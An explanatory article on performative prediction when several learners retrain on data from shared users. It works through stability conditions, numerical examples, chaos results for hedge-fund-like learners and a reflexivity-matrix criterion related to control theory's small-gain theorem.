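# The joint influence of several competing learners on the same users

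## Several learners, one population: the setting and the two questions

Many systems that make predictions about people also change what those people do, and then learn from the result. A navigation app forecasts travel times, drivers choose routes based on the forecast, and the resulting traffic provides data for the next forecast. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the data used to train and evaluate the systems that make them. Most of its theory concerns a single system, but the same people often use several, or share a road or a market with people who use the others. Each system therefore trains on behaviour that the others helped to produce. Testing one system alone doesn't show whether all of them stabilise when they run together, or how much they jointly change people's behaviour.

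A *learner* is a platform, assistant or firm that deploys a model and retrains it on data from users. Users are *shared* when more than one learner affects their behaviour or opinions.

Navigation is the clearest example. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) describes several mapping firms that each choose a rule for recommending routes. Drivers choose their roads based on these recommendations, and their choices determine the travel time on every road segment. All the firms observe the same travel times, so no firm ever sees what traffic would be like without the others' recommendations.

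The effect on real roads can be large. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), prompted by the mass adoption of routing services such as Google (with Waze) and Apple, simulated traffic on the I-210 freeway in California and the streets beside it. With no app users, roughly the situation in 2005, most drivers stayed on the freeway although the side streets were quicker. As the share of drivers using apps rose, traffic moved onto the side streets until travel times were equal, at about 17% app use. Three apps that gave the same advice and had 6% of drivers each would reach that point together, though none would come near it alone.

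Such a system may also fail to settle into a steady state. *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020) presents a traffic model with an equilibrium that maximizes traffic flow when drivers choose routes using global congestion information. If drivers can also switch routes at the next junction in immediate response to congestion, traffic density may start to oscillate.

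### Predictions that change their own data

The worry is much older than machine learning. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would alter economic activity and so become inaccurate. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the first formal reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, the function's graph must meet the line on which outcome equals forecast. A forecast at that point comes true when it is published.

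That argument proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but it gives no reason to think that a forecaster who keeps correcting past mistakes will find it. Whether the forecaster does depends largely on the direction and strength of the feedback. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples with feedback in opposite directions. If a model predicts a high chance of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, so the prediction fulfils itself. A prediction of readmission may instead negate itself by prompting follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Traffic forecasts are mostly self-negating, since drivers fill a road that an app reports as clear.

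*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a theory of machine learning. Its central concept is the *distribution map*, which takes a model's parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) and returns the distribution of data that the population produces once that model is in use. This distribution may differ from the old one in people's characteristics, their outcomes, or both. In *repeated retraining*, the learner deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys that one, and so on. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns it unchanged, which means that it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produced.

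The map is memoryless, so deploying a model today produces the same data as deploying it next year, whatever happened in between. It also gives the population's response only after that response has finished. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that traffic probably adapts to new route advice within hours, whereas loan applicants may need years to learn what a bank's model rewards. A memoryless map suits traffic much better than lending.

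### When one learner settles down

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities.

*Sensitivity*, γ, is the most that the data distribution can move per unit change in the model. The usual measure of movement is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If γ is zero, the data distribution does not depend on the model, and ordinary machine learning applies.

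*Smoothness*, β, is the most that the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters can change per unit change in a data point.

*Curvature*, α, measures how sharply the loss rises away from the learner's best model. If the loss is a bowl with the best model at the bottom, a slight tilt moves the lowest point much less when the bowl is steep than when it is shallow. High curvature therefore makes retraining less reactive. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive α.

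The letters follow Narang and colleagues. Much of the literature writes ε for sensitivity and, confusingly, γ for curvature.

The 2020 theorem of Perdomo and colleagues states that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

γβ/α < 1.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart. The data distributions that result from deploying them differ by at most γd. Because the loss is smooth, the average slopes measured on those data differ by at most βγd. Because the loss has curvature at least α, this difference can move the best-fitting model by at most βγd/α. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most γβ/α. When that factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to the same model from every starting point. After k rounds, the distance from that model is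 at most (γβ/α)^k times the initial distance.

A small example makes the numbers concrete. Suppose that a learner predicts a single quantity, which would average 1 if nobody predicted it. Publishing a prediction raises the outcome by c = 0.3 times the prediction, and some random noise comes on top:

outcome = 1 + 0.3 × prediction + noise.

The learner minimizes squared error, so its best prediction is the average of the data. For this loss α and β both equal 2, and γ is 0.3, which gives a ratio of 0.3. The learner starts at the undisturbed value, 1. Outcomes then average 1.3, so it retrains to 1.3. As it keeps retraining, the average outcome moves to 1.39, then 1.417, then 1.425. The resting point solves θ = 1 + 0.3θ, so θ = 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. The learner's distance from this point starts at 0.43 and falls to 0.13, 0.039 and 0.012, each 0.3 times the one before.

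The population ends up 0.43 above where it would have been, and only 0.3 of that comes from the first deployment. The other 0.13 comes from retraining on data that the learner had already moved, so measuring the first model's effect alone would miss it. If the feedback is self-negating, with c = −0.3, the predictions (1, 0.7, 0.79, 0.763) alternate above and below about 0.77 as they settle there. In this example, the size of c determines whether retraining converges, and its sign determines only whether the approach is steady or alternating.

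### Where the guarantee runs out

If c were 1.2, each round would multiply the error by 1.2 and the predictions would diverge, although a self-consistent prediction of −5 would still exist. The condition is a worst-case guarantee, so a particular system with a ratio above 1 may still settle. In general, though, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard when the ratio is only slightly above 1. An efficient method for a PPAD-hard problem would also compute equilibria of arbitrary games efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

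Sensitivity can also be infinite. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, stress that organisations often act on a cutoff. For example, a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and in Wisconsin's public schools the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. No finite γ describes such a jump, because an arbitrarily small change in the model can move a student across the threshold. In an extreme case, given earlier by Perdomo and colleagues and repeated by Farina and Perdomo, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction exceeds one half, and 1 otherwise. A learner that keeps retraining on this population alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and no single stable prediction exists.

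Neural networks pose a different problem because their loss is generally not strongly convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) restates the theory in terms of the model's predictions. Its sensitivity condition bounds how far the data move when the predictions change, and its convexity condition requires the loss to be strongly convex in the prediction, as common losses such as squared error are. This is also closer to how people behave, since drivers react to the route on the screen without knowing the parameters that produced it.

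This mathematics concerns a distribution map that hardly anyone has observed. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded one by deploying a range of models on real people, which would be slow, expensive, and in some settings unethical. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond. For most real platforms, γ is therefore an assumption, and researchers have mostly not collected the evidence needed to show that a commercial system satisfies the 2020 condition.

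### Three ways to have several learners

When there is more than one learner, we have to specify whose model affects whose data. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish three arrangements and illustrate them with banks.

Under the first, all the banks compete for one pool of customers, and a single distribution map takes every bank's model as input. Navigation fits this case because many apps share one road network and one set of travel times. The running example extends to this case if the outcome equals 1 plus 0.3 times the *sum* of all the learners' predictions. Each learner's data then include the full joint effect, but they don't identify which part of the shift that learner caused.

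Alternatively, each bank may have its own customers, who also respond to what the other banks do. Each learner then has its own distribution map, which depends on every learner's model. Narang and colleagues give two examples. Universities receive different sets of applications, but a student who applies to several of them shapes each application with all of their admission rules in mind. Ride-hailing platforms forecast demand to set prices, and because passengers and drivers compare platforms, demand for each platform also depends on its competitors' prices. Narang and colleagues' framework also covers the common pool, as the special case in which all the maps are the same.

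In the remaining arrangement, each bank's customers respond only to that bank's model. The banks' problems would be unrelated except that all the banks want to deploy the same model, perhaps to standardize. Researchers study how these separate learners can agree on a model that is stable for the average of their populations. Because the learners share no users, the guarantees do not apply when two systems act on the same person.

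Real markets may not match any of these exactly. Some people use one assistant, some use three, and some use none but are still affected by other people's use, such as a driver without a phone who sits in traffic that navigation apps have redirected.

### Two questions that come apart

Suppose every learner, tested alone, satisfies γβ/α < 1. Does the group settle when all of them retrain? For a group, the counterpart of a stable model is a *performatively stable equilibrium*, a set of models each of which is best for the data they jointly produce. The single-learner proof does not show that the group reaches one, because it assumes that a learner's data change only when its own model changes. In a group, the data also change when the other learners retrain. Narang and colleagues prove convergence for groups, but under a condition on all the learners' ratios taken together.

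The other question is about people more than models. Suppose each learner stays within a *per-system limit*, a bound on how far it may shift users, stated and tested for that learner. Does the total shift then stay within an acceptable *joint limit*, a bound on how far all the learners together may shift users? The answer depends partly on what the limit measures, but the question arises even when stability is not in doubt.

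Answering the stability question does not answer the question of influence, even for one learner. If c in the running example is raised from 0.3 to 0.9, the ratio is still below 1 and retraining still converges, though slowly, taking about 22 rounds to cut the error to a tenth. But the prediction now settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the population has moved nine units from its undisturbed value of 1. The 0-and-1 population, by contrast, never settles but always stays between 0 and 1.

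At 10, the learner's average prediction is exactly right and the only remaining error is noise, so its error would not reveal a problem either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces never count against it. They also distinguish two ways for a learner to achieve a low loss. *Learning* fits the model to people as they are, while *steering* moves people towards a distribution that is easier to predict or more profitable. In the example, retraining alone shifts the population as far as deliberate steering would.

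Stability does not even guarantee good prediction. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is within 2Lγ/α of the best possible one (the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces), where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. The two models are therefore close when γ is small compared with α. For stronger feedback, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem in which, for any ratio γβ/α between one half and 1, retraining converges to the model with the *highest* loss on the data it produces.

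## Retraining by several learners on shared data

Narang and colleagues extend the single-learner theorem to a group by joining all the learners' models into one list of parameters, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Learner i chooses only its own entry, xᵢ, but its data depend on the whole list. In most applications, learner i's loss depends only on its own model and data, so the learners affect one another only through people's behaviour. Narang and colleagues call such a game *separable*.

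In each round of retraining, every learner deploys a model, the population responds to all the models at once, and each learner fits a new model to the data it then collects. Narang and colleagues assume that the learners can see one another's models, since a population can hardly react to models that nobody can observe. But retraining in a separable game doesn't use this information, so a learner could retrain without knowing that the others exist.

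A performatively stable equilibrium is a set of models, one per learner, that a round of retraining leaves unchanged. It is usually not a Nash equilibrium, because a learner that accounted for its own effect on the data might do better with a different model.

### One constant for the whole group

Smoothness and curvature keep roughly their old meanings. Learner i has a smoothness βᵢ, and the group has a common curvature α, which in a separable game is the lowest curvature of any learner. Sensitivity changes more. γᵢ is now the most that learner i's data can move per unit change in the *whole list* of models. Narang and colleagues combine these quantities into one constant:

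ρ = √[(β₁γ₁/α)² + (β₂γ₂/α)² + … + (βₙγₙ/α)²].

Their Theorem 1 states that if ρ < 1, the group has exactly one performatively stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most ρ. With one learner, ρ equals γβ/α, and the theorem reduces to the 2020 result.

The proof compares one round of retraining from two lists of models, x and x′, which lead to new lists y and y′. As in the single-learner proof, replacing the data that x produces with the data that x′ produces changes learner i's average slopes by at most βᵢγᵢ times the distance between x and x′. If we stack all the learners' slopes into one vector, that vector changes by at most √Σ(βᵢγᵢ)² times the same distance, by Pythagoras' theorem.

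The other half of the argument uses curvature. On the data from x, the best models are y, so the slopes there are zero. (If a model is at the edge of its permitted range, a slope may instead point out of the range, but the argument still works.) Because of the curvature, the slopes at y′ on the same data must be at least α times the distance between y and y′. But the slopes at y′ are zero on the data from x′, so the slopes at y′ on the data from x come entirely from the change of data, which we have already bounded. Together, the two bounds imply that the distance between y and y′ is at most ρ times the distance between x and x′. Banach's fixed-point theorem then gives the unique equilibrium and the rate of convergence.

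Because the condition sums the squared ratios, learners with modest ratios can violate it together. If one learner has a ratio of 0.9, the others' squared ratios must sum to less than 0.19. Narang and colleagues relax the condition slightly for separable games by dividing each βᵢγᵢ by learner i's own curvature αᵢ, so that one learner's shallow loss no longer raises the other learners' ratios.

The condition does not account for which learners affect which others; a sharper condition records this in a matrix. A group with ρ above 1 may therefore still settle, but the condition no longer guarantees that it will, or even that an equilibrium exists.

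### What a test of one learner misses

A firm can measure how its data respond to its own model by varying that model while its competitors' models stay fixed. This measurement doesn't determine γᵢ, because γᵢ also covers changes to all the models at once.

The running example with n learners shows how large the gap is. If one learner raises its prediction by 1, the average outcome rises by 0.3. If all n raise their predictions by 1, it rises by 0.3n. By Pythagoras' theorem, this joint change in the list of models has length √n, so the sensitivity to the whole list is 0.3n/√n, or 0.3√n. α and β are equal here and cancel out. The formula for ρ then adds n equal squares and takes the root, which contributes another √n. The result is

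ρ = 0.3√n × √n = 0.3n.

Testing learners individually can make retraining look safe when the group will not converge. With four learners, a test of any one alone gives a ratio of 0.3. Correctly measuring one learner's sensitivity to all four models gives 0.6, which also looks safe, but ρ is 1.2. A regulator who put the single-learner results into the formula for ρ would get 0.3√n for n learners, which stays below 1 for up to eleven learners, even though the group stops converging at four.

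Learners need some cooperation to measure the joint response. Narang and colleagues describe a procedure that could be used, though they developed it to find Nash equilibria and it assumes that the data respond linearly. Every learner adds random noise to its deployed model, and each estimates how its data responded to everyone's noise. With three learners in the running example, this would yield three coefficients of 0.3, which add up to the joint response of 0.9. A learner that knew only its own noise could estimate only its own coefficient of 0.3.

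### From one learner to four

Suppose all the learners in the running example start by predicting the undisturbed value, 1. They see the same data, so they all retrain to the same new prediction, 1 + 0.3nθ, where θ is the old prediction. The prediction stops changing when θ = 1 + 0.3nθ, which means θ = 1/(1 − 0.3n).

| Learners | Error factor per round | Resting prediction | Shift from 1 | Shift added by the last learner | Rounds to cut the error to a tenth |
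|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 22 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −5, never reached | grows without limit | – | – |

The learners in the table are identical, and each passes the single-learner test with a ratio of 0.3. Yet the first learner shifts the population by 0.43, while adding the third shifts it by another 7.5. The total shift with all three is 9, compared with the 1.29 we would get by adding three separate shifts of 0.43.

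The third learner affects the outcome no more strongly than the first. At the resting point with three learners, each predicts 10, and each prediction raises the outcome by 3. Alone, the same learner would predict 1.43 and raise the outcome by 0.43. Its influence is seven times as large with three learners because each trains on data that the other two have raised. For the same reason, the increase of 7.5 can't be attributed only to whichever learner came last, since removing any one of the three would bring the outcome back from 10 to 2.5.

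Three learners, each with c = 0.3, together behave exactly like one learner with c = 0.9, but someone who tested the three one at a time would find 0.3 each time.

With four learners, the average outcome rises from 2.2 to 3.64, 5.37 and 7.44. With three, it rises from 1.9 to 2.71, 3.44 and 4.10. The early rounds look fairly similar, but each increment is 1.2 times the one before with four learners and only 0.9 times with three.

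In between, there may be no equilibrium. If c were one third, an equilibrium prediction for three learners would have to satisfy θ = 1 + θ, which is impossible, and every round would raise the outcome by 1. Real quantities cannot grow forever, since people have only so many hours to watch videos and roads hold only so many cars. Divergence in this model therefore means that the population keeps moving until it stops responding in the same way.

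Retraining in turns instead of all at once doesn't help here. Suppose that four learners start at 1, and that each in turn retrains until its own prediction stops moving, while the other three hold still. Every turn converges because only one model is changing and the factor is 0.3, so each learner could truthfully report convergence after its turn. But the first learner settles at 2.71, the second at 3.45, the third at 4.50 and the fourth at 6.00. When the first learner takes its second turn, it settles at 7.41.

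### Predictions that defeat themselves

Like traffic forecasts, predictions in many markets are self-negating, because people act on an expected opportunity until it disappears. If we replace 0.3 with −0.3 in the running example, the resting prediction becomes 1/(1 + 0.3n). The first learner then lowers the average outcome by 0.23, and the second, third and fourth lower it by a further 0.14, 0.10 and 0.07. Each additional learner lowers the average by less than the one before, and the total reduction never reaches 1.

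These learners can still fail to reach the resting point, because ρ is 0.3n as before. With four learners, each round multiplies the error by −1.2. Starting from 1, their predictions go to −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and 1.59, overshooting the resting point of 0.45 by more each time.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study a richer version of this case. They have in mind hedge funds that predict prices and trade on their predictions, which moves the prices. Each data point has some features x, such as macroeconomic figures, and an outcome y. The predictions do not change the features, but they push the outcome down:

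y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − … − λₙθⁿ) · x + noise.

Here θ⁰ describes how the outcome would depend on the features if nobody made predictions, θⁱ is learner i's model, and λᵢ > 0 is learner i's influence. For a hedge fund, λᵢ might represent its capital. The sum L = λ₁ + … + λₙ is the *collective influence*. Each model assigns the features non-negative weights that add up to 1, and each learner tries to minimize its squared error.

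If no feature is redundant, this system has exactly one stable point, which gives the lowest total error the learners could achieve together. It remains uncertain whether the learners reach that point.

Piliouras and Yu's learners adjust their models in each round with *exponentiated gradient* updates instead of refitting them completely. A learner calculates the slope of its loss with respect to each weight, multiplies the weight by exp(−η × slope), and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η determines how far the model moves in one round.

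Theorem 4.1 in the paper covers the case where the influences stay fixed. If the learning rates are below some threshold, the learners converge to the stable point from any start that gives every feature some weight. The rates may differ, as long as the ratio between the largest and the smallest stays bounded. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, for instance that the rest points of the updates be isolated from one another. To prove it, Piliouras and Yu find a single quantity that falls continuously along an idealized smooth path until the learners reach the stable point. They then show that sufficiently small steps stay close enough to that path to end up in the same place.

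Piliouras and Yu prove (Theorem 4.6) that for any learning rate the learners share, however small, the system is chaotic once their collective influence exceeds some level L\*. They call L\* a *carrying capacity* because a market can exceed it simply by gaining learners. They prove the result for two features, under a condition on how the features correlate.

"Chaotic" here is used in the sense of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. The system also has cycles of every length. To prove this, Piliouras and Yu start all the learners from the same model. Since there are only two features and their weights add up to 1, the whole group can then be described by a single number p, the weight on the first feature. They show that for large L the update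 rule for p has a cycle of length three, which implies chaos by a theorem of Li and Yorke.

The theorem doesn't establish how a typical group would behave, because an uncountable set can still be so thin that a randomly chosen starting point would almost never fall in it. The weights always stay between 0 and 1, so the models don't diverge even when their behavior is chaotic.

In their simulations, Piliouras and Yu gave the two features variances of 3 and 7, which puts the stable point at p = 0.7 regardless of the collective influence, and ran 100 rounds from p = 0.2. With L = 14 and η = 0.05, p never settled and the squared error fluctuated erratically. Working through the update rule by hand gives p = 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472 for the first five rounds. The behaviour persisted when the learners had to estimate their slopes from small samples. With small enough learning rates,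 p converged to 0.7.

The theorem on convergence at small learning rates and the theorem on chaos at any learning rate are compatible because the behaviour depends on the product η(1 + L). Differentiating the update rule of the simulated system shows that one round multiplies a small error near the stable point by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). With η = 0.05 and eight funds with an influence of 1 each, so L = 8, this factor is −0.89 and small errors die out. Adding a ninth identical fund changes the factor to −1.1, and the group no longer settles at that point. Lower learning rates could restore stability for the nine funds, but it would be lost again at some larger number of funds.

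The chaos theorem also applies to a single learner if its influence is large enough. As in the running example, the result depends on the total influence, which can be large when there are many learners even if each one's influence is small.

### Smaller steps cure overshoot but not self-reinforcement

A natural response is for learners to update more cautiously. Whether this works depends on the sign of the feedback. We can see this by letting each learner in the running example move only a fraction η of the way from its current prediction to the new best one.

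If predictions defeat themselves, full retraining multiplies the error by −nc, where c is now the size of the effect. A partial step keeps a share 1 − η of the old error and takes a share η of the new one, so the factor becomes

(1 − η) − ηnc = 1 − η(1 + nc).

For n learners, the factor 1 − η(1 + nc) lies between −1 and 1 if the step size η is less than 2/(1 + nc). Four learners with c = 0.3 diverge when they take full steps (η = 1). With half steps (η = 0.5), the factor is −0.1 and they converge faster than one learner does. At the same c, half steps work for up to nine learners, while ten oscillate without converging or diverging, and eleven diverge.

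If predictions reinforce themselves, the same calculation gives

(1 − η) + ηnc = 1 + η(nc − 1).

When nc is greater than 1, this factor exceeds 1 for every positive η. For four learners it is 1.2 with full steps, 1.1 with half steps and 1.02 with steps of one tenth. The error doubles in about four rounds with full steps and about 35 with steps of one tenth. The slower growth might give somebody time to notice the error, but does not stop it from growing. When nc is below 1, smaller steps aren't needed for stability and make convergence slower. They also leave the resting point unchanged, so three learners taking smaller steps would still move the population by 9.

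Narang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They also analyse learners that take small gradient steps on noisy data, and prove that the expected error shrinks to a level set by the noise if ρ < 1 and the steps are small enough. The largest step their theorem allows is proportional to 1 − ρ, so it shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. For ρ above 1, they give no step size that works for every group.

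One learner also can't generally make up for the others' full steps by taking smaller ones. With self-defeating predictions and four learners, retraining is stable if one learner moves less than halfway in each round while the other three take full steps. With eight learners, one learner taking smaller steps isn't enough, because the other seven overshoot by a factor of 2.1 among themselves whatever the eighth does. With self-reinforcing predictions, one of four learners can restore stability only by not retraining at all. If it freezes its prediction at 1, the other three settle at 13, which is further from the undisturbed value than they would settle if the fourth didn't exist.

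### Raising the curvature instead

A learner can also add a penalty to its loss that grows with the size of its parameters. This raises α, which helps whether the feedback is positive or negative. The penalty changes which model counts as best, whereas smaller steps change how quickly the learner approaches its best model.

Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, use this idea to address a practical weakness of the constant ρ. They argue that learners can't verify β when they don't know the distribution map. They also object to measuring shifts in the data by the Wasserstein distance, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They replace β and γ with a quantity that the learners can observe as they retrain. After each round, learner i divides the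 change in its average slopes caused by the new data by the distance all the models together have moved. The largest value so far is its estimated sensitivity, ε̂ᵢ. Retraining converges if α exceeds √Σε̂ᵢ², or twice that when the learners work with finite samples.

Zhong and colleagues' algorithm adds a quadratic penalty just large enough to raise α to 2.1 times √Σε̂ᵢ². In a simulation of two platforms whose predictions shift the data they predict, the platforms' root mean squared errors summed to 0.027 with the algorithm, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 with plain retraining. In another simulation, based on crude-oil exports from 28 countries in 2021, the algorithm settled within ten rounds, while plain retraining had trouble reaching an equilibrium. The researchers invented the rule for how the data respond in both simulations.

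The penalty also pulls every prediction towards zero, a drawback that these error figures don't show. In the running example with four learners, each ε̂ᵢ is 1.2 and the combined figure is 2.4, so the algorithm would raise the curvature from 2 to 5.04. Retraining then converges, with a factor of 0.48, but the learners all end up predicting too low, at 0.76 when outcomes average 1.91. In the simulated prediction game the outcomes were centred on zero to begin with, which is probably why the penalty did so little harm there.

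The algorithm also needs more information than any one learner has, because its penalty depends on the sum of all the learners' squared sensitivities. The learners would have to pool their measurements. If each of the four used only its own ε̂ᵢ of 1.2, it would raise its curvature to 2.52, and the group would still converge, but with outcomes averaging 21. If each measured only how its data respond to its own model, it would get 0.6 and conclude that its existing curvature of 2 was enough. It would then add no penalty, and the four would diverge as before.

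## Who affects whom: a sharper condition for joint stability

Two groups of learners with very different connections can have the same value of ρ. Suppose a large mapping firm strongly affects a small firm's traffic data, while the small firm barely affects the large one's. Little of any disturbance returns to the firm where it began, so the pair should settle, but the one strong effect alone can push ρ above 1. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) avoids this problem by recording each learner's effect on every other learner separately, in a table called the reflexivity matrix, Γ.

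### The reflexivity matrix

Row i of the matrix describes how the models affect learner i, and column j holds the effects of learner j. Let aᵢⱼ be the most that the average slope of learner i's loss can change per unit change in learner j's deployed model. The entry in row i, column j is

Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/αᵢ,

where αᵢ is learner i's own curvature. The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ covers the learner's effect on its own data. With a single learner it is the only entry, and it plays the part of the ratio γβ/α.

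Suppose the deployed models change from w to w′. The matrix bounds how far learner i's best response can move:

distance moved by learner i's best response ≤ Γᵢ₁‖w₁ − w₁′‖ + … + Γᵢₙ‖wₙ − wₙ′‖.

The proof follows Narang and colleagues' proof for ρ but keeps the learners' movements separate instead of combining them into one distance. The change in data shifts learner i's average slopes by at most aᵢⱼ‖wⱼ − wⱼ′‖ for each learner j. Summing these shifts over j and dividing by the curvature αᵢ gives the bound.

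In the running example, α is 2, and a unit change in any learner's prediction changes every learner's slope by 0.6. Every entry of Γ is therefore 0.3.

### What a radius below 1 guarantees

Suppose the same group retrains from two different starting points, and d lists the distance between each learner's models in the two histories. After one round of retraining, the distances are at most Γd, and after t rounds they are at most Γᵗd. The spectral radius of Γ is the long-run growth factor of these powers. If the spectral radius is below 1, the powers shrink to zero and the two histories converge.

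Individual learners can still move apart for a while. In the example of the two mapping firms, suppose that Γ has these entries:

| | Effect of the large firm | Effect of the small firm |
|---|---|---|
| On the large firm | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| On the small firm | 2 | 0.2 |

The spectral radius is 0.65. If the data respond linearly and the firms minimize squared error, ρ is 2.02, so the older condition gives no guarantee. Suppose the large firm starts one unit from its equilibrium model and the small firm starts exactly at its own. Over the next three rounds, the large firm's distance from equilibrium goes from 1 to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.13, while the small firm's goes from 0 to 2, then 0.8, then 0.64.

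Mahrous and Di Pietro handle this temporary growth by measuring each learner's error on its own scale. If we divide the small firm's errors by 4.5, the larger of the two firms' errors falls from 1 to 0.44, 0.24 and 0.14, and each value is at most 0.65 times the one before. By Perron–Frobenius theory, which covers matrices without negative entries, scales that make the largest error shrink at every step exist whenever the spectral radius is below 1. We can choose them so that the shrinking factor κ is as close to the radius as we like. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that there is exactly one performatively stable equilibrium and that retraining converges to it geometrically from any start.

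The theorem also covers imperfect retraining. If every learner misses its best response by at most η on its own scale, the group ends up within η/(1 − κ) of the equilibrium. In the running example, a lone learner that always predicts 0.1 too high settles 0.14 above the correct resting point, while three learners with the same error settle 1 unit above it.

Mahrous and Di Pietro bound the group's cumulative excess loss by also assuming that each learner's loss is smooth in its own model. A learner's excess loss in each round is the gap between its loss and the lowest loss it could have had on the same data. This gap shrinks geometrically, so the total stays finite however long the learners continue. Starting from predictions of 1 in the running example, a lone learner accumulates an excess squared error of 0.10, each of two learners accumulates 0.56, and each of three 4.3. This total measures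 only the learners' losses and leaves out the population's movement, which is 9 units with three learners.

A guarantee of convergence may also have little practical value close to the threshold. If each round multiplies the error by 0.5, cutting it to a thousandth of its original size takes 10 rounds. It takes 66 rounds at 0.9 and 688 at 0.99. Learners that retrain once a month would need 57 years to complete 688 rounds.

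### When influence adds and when it divides

When each learner fits a single number by squared error and the data respond linearly, ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Γ. The spectral radius of Γ never exceeds ρ, so the matrix condition guarantees convergence whenever the older one does. How many more cases it covers depends on how the learners' effects combine.

In the running example, the effects on common users add up. Every entry of Γ is c, so its spectral radius is nc, the same as ρ. The matrix therefore gives no improvement here, and four learners with c = 0.3 still exceed the threshold.

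Mahrous and Di Pietro's example is a *cycle*, in which each learner affects only the next one and the last affects the first. This might describe assistants that each train on text posted by the previous assistant's users. In each round, an error moves to the next learner and shrinks to c times its size, so the spectral radius is c for any number of learners. But ρ is c√n, because it combines n effects. With 16 learners and c = 0.3, the spectral radius is 0.3 and ρ is 1.2.

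Effects may instead *divide*. Suppose people have a fixed amount of attention, and a learner's effect on them is proportional to its share. The outcome is then

outcome = 1 + c × (s₁θ₁ + … + sₙθₙ) + noise,

where the shares sᵢ sum to 1. Every row of Γ contains the entries cs₁, …, csₙ, and the spectral radius is their sum, c. A new learner takes attention from the others and leaves the total influence unchanged. If the shares are equal, ρ is also c. If they are very unequal, ρ can exceed 1 because it counts the dominant learner's effect on every other learner.

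The following table compares these cases for 16 learners with c = 0.3.

| How the effects combine | Spectral radius | ρ | Resting prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add on common users | 4.8 | 4.8 | −0.26, never reached |
| Pass around a cycle | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.43 |
| Divide in equal shares | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.43 |
| Divide, with 85% for one learner and 1% for each other | 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.43 |

Whether the learners' influence adds up or is divided among them therefore matters more here than the number of learners, and testing one learner may not reveal which happens. If volunteers use only one assistant, the test gives c = 0.3 in both cases. Sixteen such results are consistent both with a group that settles 0.43 above the undisturbed value and with one that diverges.

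Many real cases probably lie in between. Someone who starts using a second assistant may spend less time with the first and also less time reading or talking to friends. Suppose each additional learner takes half of its users' time from the other learners and half from the rest of their lives. The total influence of n learners is then 0.3 × (n + 1)/2. This is 0.9 with five learners and 1.05 with six, so the group crosses the threshold at six learners instead of four.

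The single-learner guarantee also carries over completely when influence runs only one way, meaning that we can order the learners so that each affects only itself and those after it. The spectral radius of Γ then equals its largest diagonal entry, so the group settles if every learner passes its own test, however strongly the earlier learners affect the later ones.

However, the errors in such a group can grow considerably before they shrink. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated 100 learners with one-way influence and a spectral radius of 0.5, and found that a single round could multiply the overall error by as much as five. People could therefore exceed a limit on how far they may move at any time, even though the group is heading towards equilibrium.

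### Loops of influence in control theory

Control engineers reached a condition of the same form long before anyone studied performative prediction. Their *small-gain theorem* concerns stable systems that disturb one another. A system's gain is the most it can amplify a disturbance. George Zames proved the version for two systems in 1966, which says that the connected pair is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1.

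Translated to two learners, this makes clear what the individual tests leave out. The spectral radius of Γ is below 1 exactly when each learner passes its own test (Γ₁₁ < 1 and Γ₂₂ < 1) and

Γ₁₂/(1 − Γ₁₁) × Γ₂₁/(1 − Γ₂₂) < 1.

The first factor bounds how far learner 1 moves by the time its retraining settles, for each unit of lasting change in learner 2's model. The second factor does the same for learner 2 when learner 1's model changes. Their product bounds how much of a change in one learner comes back to it through the other. For the two mapping firms, the product is 0.125 × 2.5, or about 0.31. For two learners in the running example, each factor is c/(1 − c), so the product reaches 1 at c = 0.5, although each learner alone would be stable up to c = 1.

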